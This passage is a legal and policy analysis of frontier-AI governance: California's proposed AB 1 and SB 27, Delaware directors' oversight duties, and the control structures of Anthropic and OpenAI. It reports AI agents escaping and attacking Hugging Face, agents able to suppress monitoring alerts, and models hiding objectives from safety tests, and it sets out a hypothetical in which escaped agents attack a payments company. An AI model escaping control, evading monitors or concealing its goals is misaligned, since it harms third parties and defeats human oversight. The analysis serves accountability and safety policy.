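Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more demanding bill, AB 1, on December 7, 2026. It would turn SB 53 into the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Bonta and the California Department of Justice are also formal co-sponsors, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a strong supporter of the bill. Bonta, who enforces SB 53 and is suing OpenAI without relying mainly on it, evidently wants a stronger statute.

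The bill would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the law to more companies and more of the model development process, as Washenko reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, it would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development by automating AI research, would count as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz also lists provisions on critical safety incidents, penalties and emergency shutdown. State officials could stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report.

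An embedded evaluator could see things that a yearly auditor would miss. Bonta alleges that there were signs of escaped agents for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor arriving the following year could establish that OpenAI had overlooked them, but an evaluator working inside the company might have noticed them in time. This is far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff had better access than any evaluator is likely to get and, on Bonta's account, still missed or ignored the signs. Unlike the staff, though, the evaluator would have no stake in the launch date. An evaluator who knew of more than 80 incidents might also have asked why the company had disclosed only 27.

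Embedded evaluators have a rough precedent in nuclear power, where the federal regulator stations resident inspectors at plants. Those inspectors are government employees. Evaluators from private organizations would raise harder questions about who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can later take jobs at the companies they evaluated. Evaluators who work among a developer's staff every day may also grow more sympathetic to them. The bill has a section on the logistics of embedded evaluators, and those details will probably determine how independent the evaluators are.

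Senator Josh Becker introduced a companion measure, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day. It goes well beyond disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a developer can devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, delay the use of new models for AI research, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, but would not have supported such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some employees of leading laboratories have welcomed one or both bills, although one OpenAI employee worries about making the fractional computing cap a central measure.

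Both bills are at the start of the legislative process, and Congress could override them even if they pass. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced that draft, and the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

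### Can a test verify that a model is safe?

Even competent, independent auditors who are given access may be unable to confirm some of the most important claims that developers make. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that today's methods mostly examine how a model responds to tests. Such tests can show that a dangerous capability is present, but not that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had one.

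Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one always conceals it well enough to pass a behavioral test. Every model then passes, so the result provides no information and the probability stays at 5 percent, no matter how many times the test is run. Passing can lower the probability only if a model with a hidden objective is more likely to fail the test than a model without one.

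Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that could not support the claim. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to check a law's claims and the access outside evaluators have. They rank access on five levels, from lowest to highest: observing outputs, seeing documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and a role for the state inside the developer. They rate SB 53 red, their worst grade, because they think its claims about catastrophic risk require examining the model's internals, which independent evaluators cannot currently do at scale. They give the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk the middle grade, because better arrangements for access could close the gap there.

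These ratings involve much judgment. SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe and follow its own methods and to be truthful about risk. It does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that satisfying a statute is different from verifying the underlying claim, and they focus on verification. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of the earlier bill, SB 1047, which is misleading because SB 53 also has civil penalties. Their central argument does not depend on either point.

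Seth and Sankarapu's paper weakens the case for audits less than its title suggests, at least for Illinois. An auditor can examine people's actions and company records to check whether a company ran a promised test, followed up a warning or reported its results accurately, without looking inside a model. Much of what Bonta alleges could be checked this way. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on a specific capability. The danger is that a company or a regulator may then treat a clean compliance audit as evidence that the model is safe.

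For claims about hidden objectives and deception, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the model's internal computations. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught between 95 and 99 percent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If a check on the model in the earlier example were that accurate, a pass would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. This estimate is optimistic because the study measured individual responses in prepared scenarios, and a new model might deceive in ways the probe had not been trained to recognize. They agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

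The probes also required access to the model's weights and internal activity, which evaluators working under current laws do not have. Seth and Sankarapu propose first adding this kind of evidence to the voluntary agreements under which some laboratories already let outsiders test models before release. They also want legislators to limit how much a law relies on behavioral evidence. AB 1's embedded evaluators would be well placed to run such probes if the final bill gave them the access they need. A developer might object that the weights become harder to protect with every additional person who has access to them, and SB 53 already requires the developer's framework to address theft by insiders.

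## What must directors and officers do to oversee safety?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its internal governance, but it leaves directors' duties to corporate law. Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe a duty of oversight, which covers both learning of serious risks and responding to them. Delaware law applies even if a shareholder sues in California, because American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state of incorporation. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors.

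No court has yet applied the duty to a frontier developer's handling of catastrophic risk. The law comes from cases about other businesses, including an ice cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a software company.

### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers call directors' duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that a reasonable reporting system exists. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

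The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006), which describes two ways for directors to breach the duty:

- They completely fail to set up any system for reporting or control.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring the red flags it produces.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. In Stone, a bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. Its shareholders still lost their suit against the directors, because the board had set up a compliance program and received regular reports on it, and the law treats a program that fails very differently from having none.

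### When safety is central to the business

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, gave the duty more force in cases about safety. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. According to the shareholder who sued, inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and the company had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the directors did not. The board's minutes for 2014 mention a good report from a state environmental agency and an outside sanitation audit that "went well". No committee was responsible for food safety, and no rule required managers to report on it.

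The lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular reports to the board about operations. The Supreme Court reversed. In Strine's view, these measures showed that managers were following routine regulations, but not that the board had tried to stay informed about food safety, which was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

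Boeing is a closer parallel to an AI developer, because its own staff had warned about the danger. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021), the Court of Chancery allowed most of the shareholders' claims against the directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board's audit committee focused on financial risk and that Boeing's main internal body for safety complaints had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a factory manager wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off", but the warning never reached the directors.

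After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive waited a week to write to the board and then assured it that the fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay an investigation, and the second plane crashed a few weeks later. The directors argued that they had monitored the regulator's certification of the aircraft, but the court said they had done so to track production and revenue, not safety. The court also found direct evidence of what the directors knew in their emails. After the second crash, one director proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality, and the court took this as a sign that the directors knew they should already have had a process for overseeing safety.

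Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Both the Blue Bell and Boeing decisions came at an early stage, when judges must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so neither court found that the directors had breached their duty.

These cases suggest that a frontier developer cannot rely on its published documents to prove board oversight. A company could publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for every model, without its directors ever discussing either. It would meet several of SB 53's requirements, but its board would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's.

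Catastrophic risk is plainly mission critical for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose business is frontier models. It is less obviously so for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. But Boeing also had other businesses, and the court readily treated aircraft safety as central. An Alphabet shareholder would probably make the same argument about the models that Google now builds into its main products.

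### What do officers owe?

Executives usually learn of a missing safeguard long before directors do. Judge Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders had sued the company's global head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored complaints of sexual harassment for years and had harassed employees himself.

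An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it upward. Officers are generally responsible only for red flags in their own area, but an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". So the head of product at a frontier developer could not ignore evidence that a legally required safeguard was missing just because another department was supposed to build it.

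In McDonald's, Laster allowed the claim against the officer to proceed in January 2023. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that he dismissed the claims against the company's directors in March. The case shows that an officer may face a claim even when it fails against the board.

### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors and officers are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Delaware courts recognize three forms of bad faith, all of which involve intent: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and intentionally failing to act in the face of a known duty. A director who reads a report about a missing safeguard and underestimates the problem has been careless, but has not acted in bad faith. It would be bad faith if the director understood that the law requires the safeguard and still let the launch go ahead to beat a competitor.

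A knowing decision to break the law is bad faith, even if the company expects to profit from it. Directors are therefore not allowed to weigh SB 53's penalties against the gains from violating it, even though launching a model a month early could easily be worth more than a $1 million penalty.

Negligence is not enough to support an oversight claim, partly because Delaware lets companies excuse it. Under section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law, a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, and such clauses are very common. But a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. Delaware treats a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty, so the clause does not protect a director once a plaintiff has proved bad faith. If ordinary carelessness could support an oversight claim, plaintiffs could bring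 such claims to get around the clause.

Since 2022, companies have been able to extend this protection to some officers, but it does not cover derivative suits. An officer might therefore have to pay the company for grossly negligent decisions. For oversight claims, however, Laster held that shareholders must prove bad faith against officers as well.

### Does a disclosure law turn business risk into legal risk?

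Delaware courts distinguish between a company's compliance with the law and its business risk, meaning the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly. They have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risk. Citigroup shareholders lost such a case in 2009, after the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages cost it billions of dollars.

The SolarWinds case applies this distinction to technology. Russian hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies. The company discovered the attack in December 2020, and its share price fell by almost 40 percent. Its security had been poor, and it had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019. The two board committees responsible for cybersecurity did not report on it to the full board in the 26 months before the attack.

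In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by SolarWinds shareholders against the company's directors. He agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for an online software company, but the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law. A board committee had received a cybersecurity briefing in 2019, so the company had at least a minimal reporting system, and nobody had told the directors about a weak company password. Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for ignoring business risk, but no Delaware court had found one. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for his reasons in 2023.

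Before 2026, a shareholder who sued over a missing AI safeguard would have faced the same obstacle, because no American disclosure statute required a developer to keep the promises in its policy documents. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so omitting a safeguard promised there may violate California law. Directors who know this and do nothing can no longer defend their decision as a business judgment.

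I'd expect a developer's lawyers to answer that SB 53 is only a disclosure law.

Glasscock rejected a similar claim in the SolarWinds case, where the shareholders relied on guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. The guidance dealt with what companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they must protect themselves, and the shareholders never claimed that the guide was binding. This defense is much weaker for a frontier developer because SB 53 penalizes failing to follow the framework separately from making a false statement about it.

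A more serious limit is that each company writes its own framework and so decides how much of its safety work becomes a legal duty. Skipping a test that the framework makes optional, or openly weakening a commitment, may still be a business judgment.

A clear breach of SB 53 does not by itself mean that the directors acted in bad faith. Suppose an engineer forgets to run a promised test and nobody notices. The company has broken the law, but its directors have not breached their duty if they made a good-faith effort to set up a system for catching such mistakes. Delaware courts routinely reject the argument that illegal conduct proves the company's controls were inadequate and that the board must have known.

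Shareholders must also connect the board's conduct to the harm, which is harder when outsiders commit a crime. If spies stole a developer's model weights, the company could say, as SolarWinds did, that it was the victim. That argument would be much less convincing if the company's own agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

*Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman available by June 2026, reported that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance. The nearest case is a derivative suit in a California federal court, described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. It concerns copyright and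 biometric data, not catastrophic risk, but it follows the traditional pattern because the alleged red flags are violations of existing law.

Four advocacy groups also sued five frontier developers in November 2026 over autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is not a derivative suit and is not about directors' duties to their companies.

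### A shareholder's complaint, from start to finish

Suppose a Delaware AI developer promises in its framework that every model capable of cyberattacks will have an automatic cutoff, which stops the model's agents if they leave their assigned network. In March, two engineers report that the new model has no working cutoff, and their manager tells the chief technology officer. The company releases the model in May. In August, the model's agents break into a payments company and shut it down for three days. The developer loses customers and pays $900 million to settle claims. A shareholder wants the directors to compensate the developer.

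The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to sue. To proceed without the board, she must first show that asking it to sue would be futile. If the board has ten members, she needs specific facts about at least five of them, showing that each faces a substantial likelihood of liability, received a material personal benefit from the misconduct, or lacks independence from someone who faces such liability or received such a benefit.

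Directors' independence from executives can decide whether a shareholder's lawsuit goes forward. In the Blue Bell litigation, the lower court dismissed the claims against two executives because the shareholder was one director short of showing that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue them. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed about one director, who had worked for the company for 28 years. The chief executive's family had supported his career and led a campaign that got a college building named after him. The court found these ties sufficient to doubt his impartiality.

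The shareholder must also have owned shares when the misconduct occurred. Someone who buys shares in a later public offering generally cannot bring a derivative suit over an earlier launch.

Her second problem is getting evidence. She cannot demand emails or question witnesses until the lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, but she needs specific facts to survive that motion. She can look for those facts first under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, if they have a credible basis for suspicion. The disclosure laws also help, because she can read what the company promised in its published framework and what it said it had done in its transparency report.

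Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed Senate Bill 21. Before then, shareholders had sometimes obtained directors' and executives' emails when formal records were inadequate. The statute now defines "books and records" as a list of mainly formal documents. The most useful for a case about safety oversight are minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors for board or committee action, and questionnaires about directors' independence. A shareholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must specifically relate to that purpose.

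A court can order the company to produce other specific records only if she shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are necessary and essential. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the functional equivalent, so the company can't avoid disclosure by failing to keep records. But she probably won't be able to get the engineers' report or the message to the chief technology officer at this stage. A briefing that led to no board action might also fall outside the definition, which would leave a significant gap in the evidence for a claim that directors failed to act.

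If the minutes contain nothing about the framework, cutoffs or cyberattacks, she can argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety. As the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) points out, the Boeing court was willing to infer that helpful information did not exist if it was missing from the records a company produced. If she had learned of the engineers' warning from a news report or a regulator's complaint, she could add that it reached management but not the board. Her case would then closely resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors.

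The records might instead show that a safety committee met every quarter, and that the chief technology officer assured it in April that every required safeguard was in place. The claim against the directors would then probably fail, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers. The officer would be the obvious defendant, but the shareholder may struggle to prove what the officer knew without his emails. Since the directors face no serious risk of liability, they may also be free to decide whether the company should sue him. The Boeing court dismissed the claims against that company's officers because the shareholders had not shown that it would be futile to ask the board to sue.

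Her case is strongest if the April minutes show that the directors heard that the cutoff was missing, knew that the framework required it, and approved the launch anyway. She can then plead that they consciously ignored a red flag and knowingly let the company break the law. Their best defense would be that they read the framework differently, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Perhaps they believed another safeguard was enough. If the minutes record legal advice supporting that reading, the defense could well succeed, because an honest mistake about the law is not bad faith. The defense would be much less credible if the directors first mentioned this reading after the attack.

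Finally, she must show that the breach harmed the company. The SB 53 penalty is a small part of the loss, so for most of her claim she must show that a working cutoff would have prevented the attack. If her claim survives the motion to dismiss, she can obtain the emails and question the people who wrote them, and the directors will have a strong reason to settle. Any money will go to the developer, not to the payments company or its customers.

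### What does a defensible board process look like?

Directors have wide discretion over how they oversee a company. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when the board has a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports about the main risks, or outside monitors, auditors or consultants. For a frontier developer, a defensible process would probably include the following:

- A committee whose charter makes it responsible for catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. It meets on a fixed schedule and reports to the full board.
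- A report before each major release that lists every commitment in the framework, the evidence that the company has met it, and any exceptions. Management must deliver this report whether the news is good or bad.
- A way for safety staff to reach the committee without going through the executives responsible for the launch, in addition to the whistleblower reports that SB 53 requires.
- A recorded response to every serious problem, with a named person responsible and a deadline.

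If a promised safeguard is missing, the board can insist that the company add it, delay the release, or approve a published change to the framework. The last option may be bad for safety, but it is legally better than leaving the promise in the framework and breaking it.

Directors need to know how far they can trust the systems that monitor a model, but they do not need to understand how the model works internally. *Algorithmic Oversight*, by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, argues that when companies use AI to detect problems, evidence that the detector has stopped working is a new kind of red flag. The paper is about companies that use AI for compliance, but the point applies even more to companies that build AI. For example, OpenAI has reported that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so if the number of alerts falls, its board should ask why before treating the fall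 as good news.

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove good faith, but not the legal standard. Periodic reviews of the monitoring system, clear responsibility for it, and minutes that record a real discussion would all help. Weil Gotshal (2021) similarly advises boards to document their oversight in a form they can produce when shareholders demand records. A detailed record can also hurt directors who decided to do nothing, since it shows what they knew at the time.

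After a serious incident at their company, directors can less easily claim they didn't know about the risk. The July attack on Hugging Face was a red flag for OpenAI's board, which would find a second such escape much harder to defend. The attack is weaker evidence against directors at other companies, because Glasscock held that general warnings about an industry were not enough. But Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes of their own. From 2028, Illinois audits could also provide a specific warning if directors receive a report that identifies a breach of the framework.

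Directors risk liability under the duty of oversight if they avoid bad news, but the duty leaves them free to take large risks within the law. Suppose they learn that a lawful release carries a 2 percent chance of a serious incident, discuss the risk carefully and approve the release. The business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, would normally protect them even if the incident happened.

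### Have oversight claims grown too large?

Glasscock complained that oversight claims had multiplied since the Blue Bell decision. He said plaintiffs find a corporate disaster and sue on the basis that the board failed to prevent it. Courts may then judge directors with hindsight, since warnings look clearer after a disaster. Cases that survive a motion to dismiss are also expensive to defend, so directors may settle weak claims. The McDonald's decision allowed oversight claims against officers as well, an extension that Matera describes as still debated.

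Courts still dismiss most claims that directors failed in their oversight unless shareholders can plead specific facts that suggest bad faith. The directors of SolarWinds and McDonald's won their cases. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* (2026) reports that Boeing's directors also won when shareholders sued again, this time over the safety problems that led to a door plug blowing out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. Strine argued, however, that without a real requirement for board-level monitoring, the duty would be a "chimera", because managers mention operations at almost every board meeting.

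These dismissals are good evidence that careless directors rarely become liable, but the complaint about cost remains, because even defendants who win have to pay lawyers. The 2025 amendments may reduce that cost by limiting what companies must produce before a suit. They may also protect some directors who acted in bad faith, if the proof is in an email rather than the minutes.

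## Who can hold the board to account?

A director's duty matters only if someone can enforce it. Shareholders can vote directors out or bring a derivative suit, but neither is much of a threat at most frontier developers. Founders or a parent organization usually hold the deciding votes, and damages in a derivative suit cover only the company's own losses, so shareholders have little reason to complain if the board takes large risks with public safety and the company profits.

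Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and each has given a separate body power over who sits on its board: a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI. Whether this protects the public depends on whether that body would use its power, and on who could step in if it didn't.

### What does a public benefit corporation owe the public?

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires its directors to balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to go public, gives the company's purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

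The statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Suppose a board studies a model's risk assessment. It would probably be acting lawfully whether it then delayed the model for six months, at a cost of $5 billion, or released it at once.

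The duty therefore does more to protect directors who put safety ahead of profit than to compel those who don't. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors accepted Elon Musk's offer in 2022. In his view, the price was so high that refusing would have breached their duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, adds that a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than price.

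Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The threshold is very high for a large private company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation's stake of about 26 percent was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That implies the whole company was worth $500 billion, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion in shares to sue over the balancing duty. If OpenAI goes public, $2 million in shares will be enough, which would make the duty much easier to enforce, at least in theory.

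Even a shareholder who wins may not get damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors' failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the charter excuses them from paying damages. A court order to change course is a more realistic remedy. If directors knowingly let the company break SB 53, a shareholder would do better to sue for breach of the duty of oversight, since Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for that claim.

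Delaware courts have decided very few disputes about the balancing duty, and the listed companies that have adopted this form are small compared with Anthropic. Ortutay's examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company's performance. It holds a single share, called Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. According to the filing, these directors make up a majority of the board. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the other four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

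The trust has only partial control over its majority on the board. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, while other shareholders, among whom the founders hold most of the votes, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic.

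If the trustees lost confidence in the founders, they could replace three directors but might not be able to replace a fourth. Their position seems to have been stronger before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes an earlier board on which the trust elected four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie.

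The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. The public's Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent, however many Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders also own Class A shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and they would keep control after doing so. That gives them less reason to try to raise the share price, but investors could hardly punish them by selling.

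The founders can lose control temporarily or permanently. While most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes favor a proposal, so do 60 percent of the Class F votes, and the public in effect decides. The share disappears permanently once the number of founders still at the company, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days.

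The trust's share has no end date, so its influence should grow as founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but sees it more as a body for good governance than for AI safety. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which can be voted only on limited matters.

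Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers. If they disagree with a decision, they have to go through the effort of removing directors. They get advance notice of certain important actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice of these actions would not alert the trustees to a skipped safety test.

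The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors, and it is unclear who could hold them to account. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, so who can enforce its terms depends largely on its own documents.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may make shareholder suits harder. To pursue a derivative suit without the board's consent, a shareholder would have to cast doubt on the impartiality of four of the seven directors. Directors chosen by trustees with no financial interest in the company will usually look independent, so a court is more likely to let the board decide whether to sue.

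### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. The foundation has control through a special class of stock, Class N, not through the size of its stake.

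Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells material assets or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that vote on directors. The foundation keeps these powers only while it holds its Class N stock, which its board is free to give up.

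OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's. OpenAI's charter must require them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors may consider lost revenue when deciding whether to delay the release of a dangerous model.

Much depends on what counts as a safety issue. A decision to halt a release clearly does, but a decision to move computing power from safety research to a new product could be treated as ordinary business. In a report on OpenAI's compliance by lawyers at two advocacy groups, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides which issues count.

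The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking questions. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

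The committee is less well equipped to find problems on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The larger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. If the company's directors put profit ahead of safety, the foundation is the obvious body to remove or sue them, but most of its directors would have to act against themselves. The 2025 agreements required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. In early September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards.

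### What can the attorneys general demand?

Because OpenAI's foundation is a charity, public officials can enforce its duties. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Enforcement by these officials is the closest the public comes to being able to sue an AI developer's board. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has had the same leverage over it.

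Under the California agreement, Attorney General Rob Bonta gets:

- meetings with senior company executives every quarter and with members of a foundation committee twice a year, along with timely information about operations and progress toward the mission;
- 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California;
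- any information material to his review of such a change, and experts to assess it at the foundation's expense;
- a copy of the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

The agreement gives him an express right to request information only about the changes that require notice. It does not let him inspect models, test results or internal messages whenever he likes. He cannot veto the changes, but 21 days is enough time to go to court, and the agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. For anything else he must use his general powers, as he did when he issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack.

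Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments, including advance notice of significant governance changes. Both officials can act without owning shares or asking the board's permission. But nobody can force them to act, and they have many other cases.

### Musk v. Altman and the request to reopen the agreement

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission himself. He sued Sam Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026.

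Musk lost on May 18. A nine-member advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that he had missed the three-year limit for suing. The jury did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

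The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI was faithful to its mission. The trial matters more for the evidence it made public, including Kolter's testimony and executives' private messages.

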